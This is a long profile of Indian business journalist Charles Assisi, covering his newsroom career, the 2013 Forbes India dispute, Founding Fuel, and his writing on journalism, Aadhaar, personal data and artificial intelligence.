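# Charles Assisi: Indian business journalist and co-founder of Founding Fuel

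## Who is Charles Assisi, and how did he come to co-found Founding Fuel?

Charles Assisi is an Indian business and technology journalist and a co-founder and director of Founding Fuel, a digital publication on business, leadership and technology. He and his colleague N S Ramnath wrote *The Aadhaar Effect*, a book about India's national digital identity system. He has explained technology to a general audience for years, first in the business daily Mint and later in Hindustan Times.

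### Early career

In *Let's talk about writing. Seriously*, the introduction to his personal website, Assisi says he took a science degree at St Xavier's College, Mumbai, then a master's in economics at Mumbai University and an MBA at the Mumbai Education Trust (MET). In *We, The Journalists*, Assisi (2014) counted 21 years in newsrooms by March 2014, which puts his start in journalism at about 1993.

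An article in The Financial Express, a business daily, won him a PoleStar award, an Indian journalism prize, for 1999. In 2003 he launched the Indian edition of CHIP, a technology magazine from the German publisher Vogel Burda, which made him its editor while he was still in his twenties. He hired and ran the team, and worked with the company's newsrooms in Europe and elsewhere in Asia. From there he went to The Times of India as national technology editor and national business editor. This was around 2005, when two rivals, DNA and Hindustan Times, were trying to take readers from the paper in Mumbai. (He would later write columns for one of them.)

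Most of this comes from two short biographies that differ in detail. PoleStar Foundation's *Charles Assisi* gives dates for the award and for CHIP. Founding Fuel's staff profile, also titled *Charles Assisi*, gives almost no dates, but adds that he was technology editor at The Times of India, has an economics degree and won a second prize, the Madhu Valluri Award for Excellence in Journalism. The foundation calls the PoleStar prize "IT for Competitive Advantage", while Founding Fuel calls it an award "for Excellence in Business Journalism"; the foundation is the better authority on its own prize. The foundation also lists his MBA as finance and marketing, while Founding Fuel lists only finance.

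The accounts differ most on his next job. PoleStar Foundation calls him executive editor and online editor of Forbes India, "presently setting up" the magazine's operations. Founding Fuel calls him managing editor of Forbes India and editor of its sister title, ForbesLife India. These accounts are compatible, because the foundation described him before or around the magazine's launch in 2009, while Founding Fuel gives the posts he held by the time he left. Founding Fuel's text is also out of date. It credits him with "two decades of experience", while on his personal site he counts nearly three.

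### Forbes India and the departures of 2013

Network18, an Indian media group, published Forbes India under licence from the American company Forbes Media. Founding Fuel claims that the magazine was recognised as "the most influential business magazine in the country" and that ForbesLife India won critical acclaim, but the company is praising its own director and doesn't say who recognised the magazine. The evidence that the magazine sold is firmer. Network18's chief operating officer, Ajay Chacko, told a Business Standard journalist in June 2013 that it had a claimed circulation of 50,000, revenue of just over 250 million rupees, and was close to breaking even on an investment of about 300 million. In *Network18 versus the Forbes' editors*, Kohli-Khandekar contrasted those figures with 25-year-old Indian business magazines that were still struggling to make money.

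By then the people who had built the magazine were gone. In March 2013 Network18 had put R Jagannathan, editor of its news site Firstpost, in charge of all its web properties, and planned for one newsroom to supply several of them, including Forbes India. On 27 May managers told Forbes India's editor, Indrajit Gupta, that he was redundant. He refused to resign, and the company dismissed him. Assisi, executive editor Shishir Prasad and director of photography Dinesh Krishnan signed resignation letters, which Kohli-Khandekar wrote they did "under duress", and at least two of them soon disowned the letters.

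The journalists blamed their departure on a dispute over employee stock options, a right to shares in the company. Gupta said that their 2008 appointment letters had promised them the options, and that the company pushed them out once they began to insist on them. He said Network18 first denied the commitment, then offered a "dud" substitute scheme with 36 hours to accept (48 in the later legal notices), and ended their employment a day after they asked for clarifications. Das (2013) reported in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, an article for the media-criticism site Newslaundry, that Assisi is understood to have asked Jagannathan whether he had become "redundant" and a "hindrance" because he had raised the matter of his options.

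Chacko rejected this. He said the subsidiary that ran Forbes India was still losing money and its shares had negative value, so there was nothing to give options in. He put the total sum at stake at about 17 million rupees, while the journalists put it at about 20 million, and said it was too little to drive a decision at a group of that size. He blamed a "clash of work styles" over the shared newsroom. He also told Das that the editors had signed settlement papers and taken compensation, so the matter was "a closed chapter".

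The Hindu reported that Assisi and Krishnan returned their settlement cheques and, with Gupta, sent legal notices on 18 June asking for reinstatement, their dues and damages. Prasad chose not to fight. The three argued in the notices that a resignation under coercion is invalid, and that the company had in effect terminated Assisi without cause by keeping him from his work. Network18 continued to deny that stock options were the issue. Gupta said at the time that the company had not replied to the notices.

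Journalists' bodies mostly sided with the editors, though more over how the exits were handled than over the money. The Mumbai Press Club called the method "nothing short of shameful". The Editors Guild of India complained that the company had failed to show "elementary courtesy", but left it to another forum to decide between the two explanations, according to Business Standard's *Editors Guild's concern over removal of Forbes India editorial*. Das was less sympathetic. She wrote that business journalists had spent years applauding companies that hired and fired as the market required, and could hardly object when their own employer did it. Gupta answered that the editors did not dispute the company's right to restructure, only its refusal to pay what it had promised. That seems a fair distinction, if the promise was as firm as he said. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company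 can want a merged newsroom and be glad to lose the people pressing it for shares.

### Founding Fuel

Less than two years later, Gupta and Assisi were in business together at Founding Fuel, a media and learning platform for entrepreneurs that went live on 16 March 2015. Rediff's *Former Forbes India editor floats digital media platform* (2015) presented it as Gupta's launch. In the trade press, afaqs!'s *Founding Fuel, a digital media and learning platform, launched* named three founders: Gupta, Assisi and C S Swaminathan, a former president of TutorVista, the publisher Pearson's online learning business. Founding Fuel's own list, *Founding Members*, names five, adding Ramnath and Sveta Basraon, the head of operations.

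According to Founding Fuel's *Founders' Podcast*, the three co-founders, Assisi, Gupta and Swaminathan, "quit large, established firms" in search of new meaning. Newspaper coverage from 2013 suggests that this is a generous description of how Assisi and Gupta left Network18.

The founders funded the launch themselves and thought they might seek outside money within a month, MediaNews4U reported in *Former Forbes India editor Indrajit Gupta floats digital media platform Founding Fuel* (2015). They planned to earn revenue from advertising and sponsorship, and Gupta hoped to attract banks, insurers and technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. Mint agreed to carry two pages of Founding Fuel's material on entrepreneurship every week, and Ping, a digital television network, agreed to make video with the company. An advisory council of prominent business figures, including Harsh Mariwala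 of the consumer goods company Marico and the chief executive of PepsiCo's India region, would guide the team. The founders planned to add online courses, webinars, a mobile app and a marketplace where lawyers and accountants could pitch to entrepreneurs. The focus would stay on "telling compelling stories", Assisi told afaqs!, but the company also meant to produce learning that entrepreneurs could apply directly.

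The Founding Fuel of 2026 is a different business, aimed at leaders of organisations more than at people starting them. It has three parts:

- Publishing is free to read, and readers who wish to support it can. Founding Fuel asks them for a voluntary contribution of any size. There is a weekday newsletter on business and a Saturday strand on culture and ideas, FF Life.
- The learning programmes take leadership teams out of the boardroom, for instance into the homes of families at different income levels and into kirana stores, the small neighbourhood groceries where much of India shops.
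- The convened discussions draw on a network of thinkers and practitioners from business, academia, policy and the arts, often behind closed doors.

Organisations pay for the second and third through what Founding Fuel's *Who we are* calls "institutional partnerships". The company does not say how much each part brings in.

In 2026 it rebuilt its website around this model. In *Designing for Signal*, Assisi interviewed Shrinath V, the product adviser who led the work. Assisi mostly asks questions, so the case for the new design is Shrinath's. Shrinath thought that the three parts already fed one another but that visitors could not see this, because the old site put them in separate sections. His team reorganised the navigation, page layouts and links so that an essay now leads to related essays, programmes and events. They worked in small steps and checked how each change worked. They also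 removed elements that interrupted reading, and decided against the extra prompts and clickable items common on media sites that depend on volume. Assisi said the work "wasn't a redesign" but "a reconfiguration". Neither man offers figures on whether people now read or give more.

### His views on journalism

Removing prompts and asking readers for money is consistent with what Assisi has argued since before Founding Fuel existed. He believes that journalism in India is in poor shape, that journalists did much of the damage, and that readers who will not pay for news share the blame.

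Assisi (2015), in *You are the problem*, starts with the money. Using figures from the salary website PayScale, he puts the median pay of an Indian news journalist at a little under 300,000 rupees a year, and that of a public relations professional with similar experience at 2 million. An editor with 20 years behind them earns 1 million, half as much as the publicist. With resources so lopsided, he argues, the publicists win, and the result is "churnalism", a BBC journalist's word for copying out press releases with little or no change. He went looking for examples. A Google search found 244 outlets that had run one government release on land acquisition word for word, and 56 that had reproduced a banker's quote from a press release distributor without, he writes, checking it with the banker. Two searches cannot show how common the practice is, and one would expect a government announcement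 to travel widely. They do show how little it costs to fill a page this way. (A note under the column dates it to January 2014, but it discusses a release of 29 December 2014, so the year must be a slip for 2015.)

Assisi then criticizes the audience in the column. Publishers sell newspapers for less than they cost to produce, and advertisers make up the difference. Online, Facebook, Twitter and Google learn what people already like and show them more of it, so readers seldom see views they dislike. As small correctives, Assisi suggests following people you disagree with, trying a search engine that does not track you, and paying for good work. He warns that a publication that depends on advertising will sooner or later give in to whoever controls the money.

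Four months later he was harder on his colleagues. In Founding Fuel's *Confessions of a practising journalist* (2015), which first ran in Mint, he writes that his "tribe misused the power vested in them", and describes how:

- Companies practise "access journalism": they talk only to reporters who repeat their lines, and cut off those who do not. One businessman refused to speak to a prominent magazine unless it put him on the cover, and it did.
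- They fly reporters to conferences, with fine hotels, gifts and sometimes dollars for expenses, and expect praise in return. Editors hand out these trips as rewards, which is how a political reporter ends up covering a technology conference in San Francisco.
- In the mid-1990s, companies about to sell shares gave out envelopes of gift vouchers at press conferences. Publicists bought the vouchers back from journalists at a small discount and passed them to the next client at full value.
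- Some reporters ask the publicist to transcribe the interview, then print the transcript more or less as it comes, with whatever the publicist has added or removed.

He heard about the last of these from a young publicist while teaching a writing workshop at her firm. She asked whether journalists who worked like that deserved contempt, and he agreed that they did. He names no companies or people in any of these stories, so readers have only his word for them. But he had spent two decades in the newsrooms he describes and had little to gain from embarrassing them.

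Assisi's practical advice in the essay is good. He tells readers to be suspicious of unbroken praise, to ask why nobody in a story disagrees with its hero, to ask what a number is being compared with, and to read more than one publication, since some media houses hold stakes in the companies they cover. He is especially wary of the fashion for start-ups, which he calls a bubble. He says digital platforms write breathlessly about funding rounds while newspapers add pages on entrepreneurship to catch up. He doesn't mention that he had launched Founding Fuel, a digital platform for entrepreneurs, seven weeks earlier, or that it was filling two such pages a week in Mint, the paper he was writing in. His warning about purse strings also applied to Founding Fuel, which first planned to live on advertising and sponsorship. Readers now support its articles, which is closer to what he recommended.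 But the companies that pay for its programmes and discussions are part of the business world its journalists cover, and by his own reasoning readers should keep that in mind.

By 2020 Assisi was advising readers on which news to pay for. Founding Fuel's *The ultimate guide to good journalism*, which he wrote with help from Swaminathan and Ramnath, compares news to food: it is plentiful, much of it is junk, and consuming more does not make anyone healthier. His first choice is The Wall Street Journal, at 450 rupees a month, for its breadth and value. He finds The New York Times and The Washington Post too absorbed in Donald Trump for a reader in India, though he admires the Post for covering the misdeeds of Amazon, whose founder owns the paper ("Imagine that happening in India!"). The Caravan is the one Indian publication he says he will not give up, because of its long, deeply researched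 narratives. He also praises Alt News and BoomLive, which trace false stories to their sources, and asks readers to support Alt News, a non-profit that depends on donations.

The guide also shows why a reader should distinguish his text from the unsigned "TL;DR" summary that Founding Fuel prints above it. According to the summary, the Financial Times is worth having for its "global relevance", but Assisi praised its relevance to an Indian audience and complained about the price. The summary also omits The Caravan and the fact-checkers, and recasts the piece as advice for business leaders.

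Assisi remains hopeful about journalists. In *Opinion is free. But is it trustworthy?*, he describes a dinner with wealthy investors who assumed that social media had made people like him obsolete. He borrows his reply from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that we should ask whether a particular person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and therefore trustworthy, rather than whether trust in general has declined. Assisi reasons that anyone can now publish an opinion, but few people are trustworthy in this sense, and those who are will keep their readers. He had discussed the question with Haresh Chawla, a former group chief executive of Network18, who said he liked journalists because they listen to many kinds of people.

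This test is a sound standard for judging journalists but a weaker forecast. It shows who deserves an audience, but many readers in Assisi's own columns from 2015 preferred something free and flattering. He also counts himself among the trustworthy mainly because he has spent two decades in the business. That experience is evidence of competence but little evidence of honesty, and his own 2015 essay describes journalists selling their gift vouchers for cash.

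### Where his columns have run

Notes under the reprints on Founding Fuel and on his personal site show that Mint, or its website Livemint, first published several of these pieces. Assisi later wrote for Hindustan Times. *Articles by Charles Assisi*, a copy of his author page at the paper, lists two concurrent columns in the first half of 2024. "Life Hacks" appeared about every two weeks, on subjects such as ageing parents, saying no, and turning 50. The other appeared almost weekly and covered business and technology, including the troubles of the payments company Paytm, India's plans for chip factories, cryptocurrency, identity checks at banks, and occasionally artificial intelligence. Some columns later appeared on his own site. In *Why I write*, an expanded version of a Hindustan Times column, Assisi (2024) calls writing "an act of rebellion against silence" in an economy that trains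 people to consume.

Assisi also lists bylines with the Association for Computing Machinery, the international society of computing professionals, and in Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering institute IIT Madras. He teaches writing to executives and to undergraduates at his old college. Most of his work, though, is on Founding Fuel, where an older contributor page listed 106 articles. The recent ones are mainly for FF Life and are more personal than the business reporting he began with. They include essays on a college debate, a photographer's career, a health scare, and how speech-to-text software affects the way people think.

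## What has he argued about digital identity and personal data?

Assisi's book with Ramnath is about Aadhaar, and most of his views on personal data grew out of it. They spent two years interviewing people who had built the system, invested in it or fought it. Assisi ended up firmly in favour of Aadhaar but unhappy with some of the ways the government and companies were using it.

### How Aadhaar works

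The Indian government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 and made Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, its first chairman. To enrol, residents give their name, gender, date of birth, address and the name of a parent or husband, along with fingerprints and iris scans (Khera, 2019, *Aadhaar*). UIDAI then issues a random 12-digit number. Chowdhry, Goyal and Ahmed (2021) put the number of holders at 1.25 billion in *Digital Identity in India*.

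When someone collects subsidised grain, the shop can send their Aadhaar number and fingerprint to UIDAI, which answers only yes or no. With the person's consent, a second service, eKYC (electronic "know your customer"), gives a bank or phone company their photograph, address and date of birth. Pensions, scholarships and cooking gas subsidies also use Aadhaar, according to the University of Washington's *The Aadhaar Card*.

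### His case for Aadhaar

Oxford University Press published Assisi and Ramnath's *The Aadhaar Effect* in October 2018 as the first in a series of books from Founding Fuel. It tells how Nilekani's team built Aadhaar and the digital services around it. The book's case rests on a distinction between "functional" and "foundational" IDs, which Puliyenthuruthel (2018) highlights in *Book Review*. A functional ID, such as a ration card or driving licence, entitles the holder to something and doubles as proof of identity. Aadhaar is a foundational ID, which establishes only who someone is, and governments and businesses can build on it.

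Assisi's own articles are blunter. In Founding Fuel's *Universal basic income, automobiles, and digital identity* (2018), he takes up the British economist Tim Harford's question of whether governments should offer people a basic income or a job if robots take their work. Assisi answers that India can do neither well until it knows who its people are. He writes that at least 400 million of the poorest Indians have no identity, while some 100 million at the top can acquire several. He contrasts this with Britain, where he says nobody questions an identity card called Validate UK. This example is wrong and weakens his argument, because Validate UK is a private proof-of-age card. Britain abolished its national identity card in 2010, so the British debate he envied was taking place without one.

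He makes the economic case for Aadhaar in Founding Fuel's *Aadhaar and we the people of India* (2017), an updated Mint column. He argues that better-off Indians use multiple identities to dodge tax and to claim benefits meant for the poor. If everyone has a single identity that can't be duplicated, the state can pay benefits directly and collect more tax to fund them. He therefore supports linking Aadhaar to PAN, the number Indians use to pay tax.

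The 400 million figure is doubtful. Crishna (2020), an engineer who petitioned the Supreme Court against Aadhaar, notes in *Alarmingly Simplified Data Gathering* that by the government's own account only 0.03% of people enrolled without an existing document. The claim is just as hard to reconcile with a figure from Assisi's co-author, Ramnath, who writes in Founding Fuel's *The curious case of Section 57* (2018) that about 219,000 people had to enrol through an "introducer" because they had no other identification. Assisi could fairly reply that a village ration card is poor proof of identity in another state, though that is a different problem from having no identity at all.

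There may also have been fewer duplicates than he supposed. Sabnavis (2018), in *Book review*, reports that fake PAN cards removed from the system came to just 0.47%. Sabnavis adds that the state can identify someone without knowing whether they are poor enough to deserve a benefit.

### Exclusion, privacy and surveillance

The critics' most serious charge is that Aadhaar keeps food from people entitled to it. The economist Reetika Khera studied an early trial in Andhra Pradesh in 2013, in which ration shops checked customers' fingerprints. She liked the computerised records, but customers told her the old method was quicker, some Aadhaar numbers did not match the ration database, and one woman went without her ration because the machine could not verify her. Khera thought a door-to-door survey could have found the fake beneficiaries. When Assisi and Ramnath asked her whether things had since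 improved, she said no and pointed to people shut out in Rajasthan and Jharkhand. Assisi and Ramnath also write that an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died of hunger in September 2017 because her Aadhaar was not linked to the ration system.

This account comes from their book, in an extract that Scroll.in ran as *Meet the Aadhaar naysayers*. The extract treats the critics with respect, but Assisi is more impatient with them in his December 2017 column. He accepts that a system of this size will exclude some people, but suggests that somebody may have stolen the identities of those who went hungry in Jharkhand. He says the remedy is better technology, which he expects because of Moore's Law. He takes the law to mean that technological systems improve exponentially every 18 months. But Moore's Law is an observation about how many transistors fit on a chip, and it doesn't predict when scanners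 will read a labourer's worn fingerprints or when a village will get a signal. Families that have lost their rations also need help sooner than 18 months.

Crishna also notes that ration dealers have long cheated by handing over less grain than they record. A fingerprint can't reveal this because it shows only who came to the shop, not how much grain they received. He says several states nearly eliminated losses by tracking grain earlier in the supply chain instead.

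Usha Ramanathan, a legal researcher, objects to the purpose of the system. She welcomed the project at first but changed her mind after hearing Nilekani present it. She told the two journalists that an identity project gives power to the poor, while an identification project gives power to the state. Another critic, the technologist Sunil Abraham, warns of data theft and of input errors that are hard to correct in a central biometric database, according to Firstpost's *Dissent on Aadhaar*.

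Assisi concedes much of Ramanathan's point about power. In Founding Fuel's *A brief history of money, identity and Aadhaar* (2017), he wrote that nothing suggests the state would refrain from manipulating Aadhaar "if push comes to shove". He still held that privacy, like the right to earn money, is a right with exceptions, and complained that Indians who feared Aadhaar gave Amazon their data without protest. That comparison is weak, because a poor family cannot leave the ration system the way a shopper can leave Amazon. By December he had also conceded that making people link their accounts to Aadhaar "violates the spirit" of a voluntary project, and he expected the courts to correct this.

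Reviewers disagreed about how far the book shares his enthusiasm. Sabnavis found it fair overall, with "a tilt towards eulogising" Aadhaar. Manish, in *And Aadhaar lived happily ever after…*, was hostile. He thought it glorified Nilekani and did little to explain how so many people came to enrol. Puliyenthuruthel, who knows both authors, recommended it but wanted to know how a voluntary ID had become mandatory and whether the claimed savings were real, the questions on which Assisi's case most depends.

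### The 2018 judgment and the three laws

The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar as constitutional by four votes to one on 26 September 2018, after Assisi and Ramnath had written the book but before it came out. The government could require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits, PAN and income tax returns, but nobody would need it to open a bank account or get a mobile phone connection. The court also struck down the part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that let companies and individuals verify people's identity based on a contract, and a rule that only UIDAI could file complaints under the Act. Justice D Y Chandrachud dissented, calling it a fraud on the constitution to pass the law as a money bill, which avoids a vote in the upper house.

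Ten days later, Assisi drew lessons for business in Founding Fuel's *Aadhaar and tech entrepreneurs* (2018), which the site also lists as "Aadhaar and the three laws of tech for entrepreneurs". He drew the laws, which he calls rules, from his conversations with founders and investors.

Assisi argues that opposition to Aadhaar was inevitable because all technologies are opposed at first. He relies on Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar who spent 16 years studying resistance to innovation. Juma found that people resist a technology when they already have an alternative, and that those with money in the old one organise the opposition. Coffee, for example, met more resistance in Europe, which had beer and wine, than in the Middle East. Assisi may be right that opposition was inevitable, but that doesn't make the critics wrong. Doctors opposed leaded petrol in the 1920s, and they were right. Juma's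 finding about financial interests also doesn't explain Khera's opposition, since she had no stake in the old ration system.

**All technologies must reach a critical mass.** An investor told Assisi that he had imagined four possible verdicts, from a total ban to free use by anyone whose customers agreed. The investor ruled out both extremes and bet on something ambiguous in between. Assisi thinks the investor was right, because over a billion people already had a number and no court would take it away overnight. He argues that India clamped down on bitcoin and driverless cars before enough people cared about them.

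This was a good prediction, since Parliament amended the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar for customers who chose it. But the rule also rewards whoever enrols the most people before a judge can object, and critics complained that the state had pressed people into enrolling. Open Magazine's *The Three Sins of Aadhaar* (2017) had already argued that start-up habits and a "too big to fail" ethos do not suit a national identity system.

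The entrepreneurs in Assisi's account reasoned that all technologies have a shelf life. eBay had closed its Indian business and Nokia had faded, so they expected Aadhaar to fade too and thought they should move fast. One investor told him that if Aadhaar lifted a few hundred million people out of poverty first, it would have done its job. But people will still have the same fingerprints after the system that stores them is gone.

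### Who should own personal data?

Assisi was much less relaxed when a company took his own data. In the December 2017 column, he describes a financial firm's advertisement that offered to use his Aadhaar number to tell him instantly whether he qualified for a loan. He knew the number could not reveal this, but he clicked anyway. The site asked for his address, income and other details. He typed in random answers, and it turned him down. Within hours, sales agents for two banks called with loan offers that matched what he had entered. He concluded that the firm had traded his data, and asked whether he could sue.

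His remedy comes from India Stack, the set of digital services built around Aadhaar. As he describes it, a loan applicant would let several banks see their records for a limited time, choose the best offer, and then withdraw permission. He wanted the same for social media, so that anyone who left Facebook could take their past data and Facebook could keep none of it. He reports that Bill Gates said this idea "can kill Facebook."

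He turned this into a general policy in Founding Fuel's *Why anti-trust is antiquated for Big Tech*, written after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019. The argument runs as follows:

1. Breaking up Facebook would not work, because WhatsApp or Instagram could grow just as large on its own.
2. European fines stifle innovation, and China's ban on foreign platforms needs an authoritarian state, so India should copy neither.
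3. The real power of a company like Swiggy or Zomato, India's two big food delivery apps, is that it controls access to customers. It collects data on what they want and can steer them to the restaurants that earn it the most. It can also make restaurants help pay for its discounts, or drop them from search results if they refuse.
4. Customers pay too, by giving up data that the app then treats as its own. Assisi accepts that all this is technically ground for an antitrust case, but thinks the companies would argue their way out.
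5. The law should therefore make data the property of the person it describes. People would share it with whichever app served them best and move it when they were unhappy, so apps would have to compete on service.

Assisi credits the idea, which he calls "data democracy", to a draft that Nilekani and Sanjay Jain presented in 2017. He admits that it does not answer every question.

Suppose a Swiggy customer moves three years of order history to Zomato. Zomato can now recommend dinner as well as Swiggy did, which is a real gain. But she could have installed Zomato anyway, and her order history was never the main thing keeping her on Swiggy. A new rival would still need couriers, restaurants and millions of other customers. The restaurants, whose treatment worried Assisi most, would get nothing unless customers shared their data with them directly. Swiggy would keep whatever it had learned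 about people like her from everyone else's orders.

Data rights therefore look like a useful addition to competition law but a poor replacement for it. The law professor Ormerod mostly favours regulating data directly, as Assisi does, but considers competition policy essential against firms "too big to meaningfully regulate". The AI Now Institute's *Antitrust and Competition* goes further and argues that competition law is well designed to deal with such firms, since it can change a company's structure and its conduct.

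Assisi's forecast that nobody could use antitrust law against these companies has proved only partly right. The US government won its search case against Google and by October 2024 was proposing remedies, which Hendrix (2024) discussed with the antitrust campaigner Barry Lynn in *From King James to Google*. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But two months later another US judge rejected the government's case for separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook's parent company.

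India has since adopted part of what Assisi wanted. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, companies generally need consent to use personal data, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. People can ask a company to correct or erase their data. Registered "consent managers" can handle permissions on their behalf, much as in his loan example. But the Act does not make data anyone's property. It also omits the right to move data from one company to another, which earlier drafts included and his plan for competition depends on. The government can exempt its own agencies from the Act on grounds such as security and public order. The rules, issued in November 2025, gave companies 18 months before most of their duties took effect.

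### Employee monitoring, BigBasket and data after death

Three shorter pieces cover narrower problems. Founding Fuel describes the one on employee monitoring as a look at the economic, technical, legal and ethical problems for employers who want to watch staff working from home. The second describes the data breach at the online grocer BigBasket as one of a series of similar breaches, all revealed by the firm Cyble, and discusses what digital businesses can do. The third is about which parts of a person's digital history are worth keeping after death, and who should control the accounts and passwords. The 2023 Act now requires companies to tell people when a breach affects them, and lets people nominate someone to exercise their data rights after they die.

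News prompted most of Assisi's writing on data. He wrote about privacy when the Supreme Court was considering it, about entrepreneurs after the Aadhaar verdict, and about antitrust when American regulators were looking at Big Tech. In his larger essays from December 2017 onwards, he consistently argues that data belongs to the person it describes and that others should need permission to use it. This principle is missing from his July 2017 essay, where he said that neither Amazon nor Aadhaar should face curbs. He applies the principle more strictly to companies than to the state. He wanted Facebook to hand back all the data it held on a departing user, but never proposed that people on welfare be able to withdraw their fingerprints from UIDAI without losing their rations.

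## What has he written about artificial intelligence?

Assisi writes about AI mainly as a user. His columns are about choosing books, buying headphones and dictating to a laptop, and he writes little about how the systems work or what governments should do about them. He was enthusiastic at first, had doubts by November 2017, and has alternated between enthusiasm and doubt since.

### The 2017 columns

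The enthusiasm came in a column whose tone he later called breathless. He presented Amazon as a company powered by AI and saw the future in its patent for "anticipatory shipping", which means sending goods towards customers before they order them. He also wrote about Girish Nathan, a senior scientist at Microsoft who works on AI. Around this time he was using AI to bring down his heart rate, and got it to 72 beats a minute, which he considered ideal. (Doctors regard anything from 60 to 100 at rest as normal.)

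He had second thoughts in Founding Fuel's *Man versus machine* (2017), which first ran in Mint. He argues that algorithms can predict what a customer will buy but can't match a good shopkeeper's knowledge of the customer. Mr Shanbhag, who owned the Strand Book Store in Mumbai, knew what each of his regulars liked and could find a good book for a student with little money.

His main example is R Sriram, who founded the Crossword bookshop chain with his wife, Anita. Some books in its shops carried the words "Sriram Recommends", with no review attached. Sriram told Assisi that he had to read at least 500 books to reach a shortlist of 100, and then picked only those he really liked. He said the chosen titles contributed at least 15% of sales. Assisi, who was poor at the time, treated the label as decisive. He thinks it worked because Sriram also came from a family that had to save up for books,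 and knew the cost of choosing a bad one.

Sriram was less critical of AI than the column's title suggests. He thought it did a very good job but needed humans to get it started because, as Assisi sums up his answer, "people trust people—not algorithms". He pointed out that Amazon had paid $150 million for Goodreads, a site where readers review books, and that Apple Music employed people as well as AI to choose music. "Sriram Recommends" also combined people and software, since Sriram used the chain's sales data along with his own reading.

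Assisi then describes buying a headset. A replacement from Apple cost about 2,000 rupees, and Amazon confused him by suggesting more products each time he settled on one. He walked into a small phone shop near his home, where the young man at the counter recommended a Philips model for 550 rupees. Assisi checked Amazon on his phone and found it for 312. The man lowered his price to 400, which he said left him a profit of 20 rupees, and Assisi paid. He felt he had received honest advice, a chance to try the headset, and a promise to replace it on the spot if it broke.

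The purchase was reasonable, but it is a poor argument for trusting people over machines. The shopkeeper first asked for 238 rupees more than Amazon did, and Assisi saved 150 rupees because he checked. He paid the remaining 88 rupees for convenience and a better guarantee, which a large retailer can also sell.

His grocer, Kanjilal, is a much better example. He knows what every family in the apartment block needs, delivers a loaf of bread on credit, and extends that credit for two or three months when Assisi is broke. He can do this because he has watched the family's spending for years and hears the local gossip when something goes wrong. Assisi thinks Kanjilal judges credit better than CIBIL, India's best-known credit bureau. That may well be true, because a credit bureau records late payments but not the reasons for them. But Kanjilal has no such history with a family that moved in last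 week, and a family that is the subject of false gossip has nobody to appeal to. Assisi also seems oddly relaxed when he writes of the grocer, "He knows everything about me." A month later, he asked whether he could sue a loan site that had learned far less about him.

"People trust people" is not well supported as a general rule. In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. People's trust therefore depends on the task and on what they have seen go wrong. None of these experiments tested the situation Assisi cares about, in which the adviser has known the person for years.

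He was careful to say that AI could not do these things "yet". Whoever wrote the unsigned summary above the column left out the "yet" and promised business leaders a kind of trust "that AI cannot replicate". Assisi was wise to include it, because chatbots can now do some of what he thought recommendation algorithms could not. He thought the algorithms could only nudge readers towards more of what they had already bought, and could not persuade them to try something unfamiliar. A reader can now tell a chatbot what they are tired of and get a suggestion with reasons, though the chatbot still won't let them take the book and pay later.

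### Instinct, data and a chip in the head

Assisi takes a different view in an older column, *The nonsense that is gut instinct*, where he rejects the conventional wisdom that our instincts are always right and says the evidence favours relying on data. Someone who followed that advice would have bought the headset from Amazon. The advice is easier to reconcile with the example of Sriram, whose judgement was hardly a hunch because it was based on hundreds of books and a lot of sales figures.

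Assisi was at his most enthusiastic in *A chip in the head*, which Founding Fuel published after Elon Musk's company Neuralink demonstrated a brain implant in August 2020. The device could help humans do much more, and Assisi wanted one. Neuralink's first human patients, from 2024, were paralysed people who used it to control a computer. Giving a paralysed person that ability is a far stronger reason for brain surgery than helping a healthy person do more.

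### The newsletter that GPT-4 wrote

In November 2023, Assisi put his name to an issue of FF Life written mostly by GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model at the time. The issue, *GPT-4 and ChatAI could be your digital genie*, introduces chatbots to readers who have never used one. The Founding Fuel team gave GPT-4 questions a beginner might ask. They set the output to "precise", asked for accessible and slightly funny language, and told the model to cite its sources. They then checked the parts that came with citations and made minor edits. AI also generated the pictures.

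Founding Fuel was open about all this, and the result is readable. GPT-4's text compares a search engine to a librarian who hands over a stack of books, and a chatbot to a personal librarian who reads them and reports back. Assisi had praised Mr Shanbhag for a similar service in 2017. The text also suggests using add-on software to translate, summarise long texts, search the web and tutor students.

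The editing was too light, however. GPT-4 wrote in one paragraph that it is a parrot that "understands" words, and in a later one that ChatGPT doesn't understand content as people do. It also expanded LLM as "Language Model", omitting "large". The published article has no citations, so readers cannot tell which parts the team checked, even though it warns them to verify what chatbots tell them. GPT-4 also wrote the passage on whether governments should regulate AI, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Assisi's opinion. That passage compares regulation to traffic laws and warns against both too much and too little.

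The team gives its own view in the introduction, where it asks whether to worry that software can now write. It answers that the software is a "powerful ally" and that ignoring it is "living in denial". The team settles the question quickly, even though Assisi had in 2015 blamed cheap, copied text for much of what was wrong with Indian newspapers, and software that writes for almost nothing makes that problem worse.

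Later research has made the question harder to dismiss. According to London Tribune's *AI wins Imitation Game*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested AI models that imitate the style of human writers and found that readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert writers. IISc's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, an account of a talk about the study, puts the cost of 100,000 words of raw text at $25,000 from an expert writer and $53 from a model tuned to imitate one author. Readers liked the AI text less when it was full of clichés, which also made it easier to detect as AI. The study is about prose, so it doesn't show whose advice people trust. But its findings are bad news for people who write for a living, and AI seems to be more a competitor to them than an "ally".

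### Columns in Hindustan Times

Assisi published 28 columns in Hindustan Times between January and June 2024, three of them mainly about AI. In January he wrote about AI and fake news, drawing on the work of Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking site BoomLive. In April he asked whether investors in AI needed a more sober approach.

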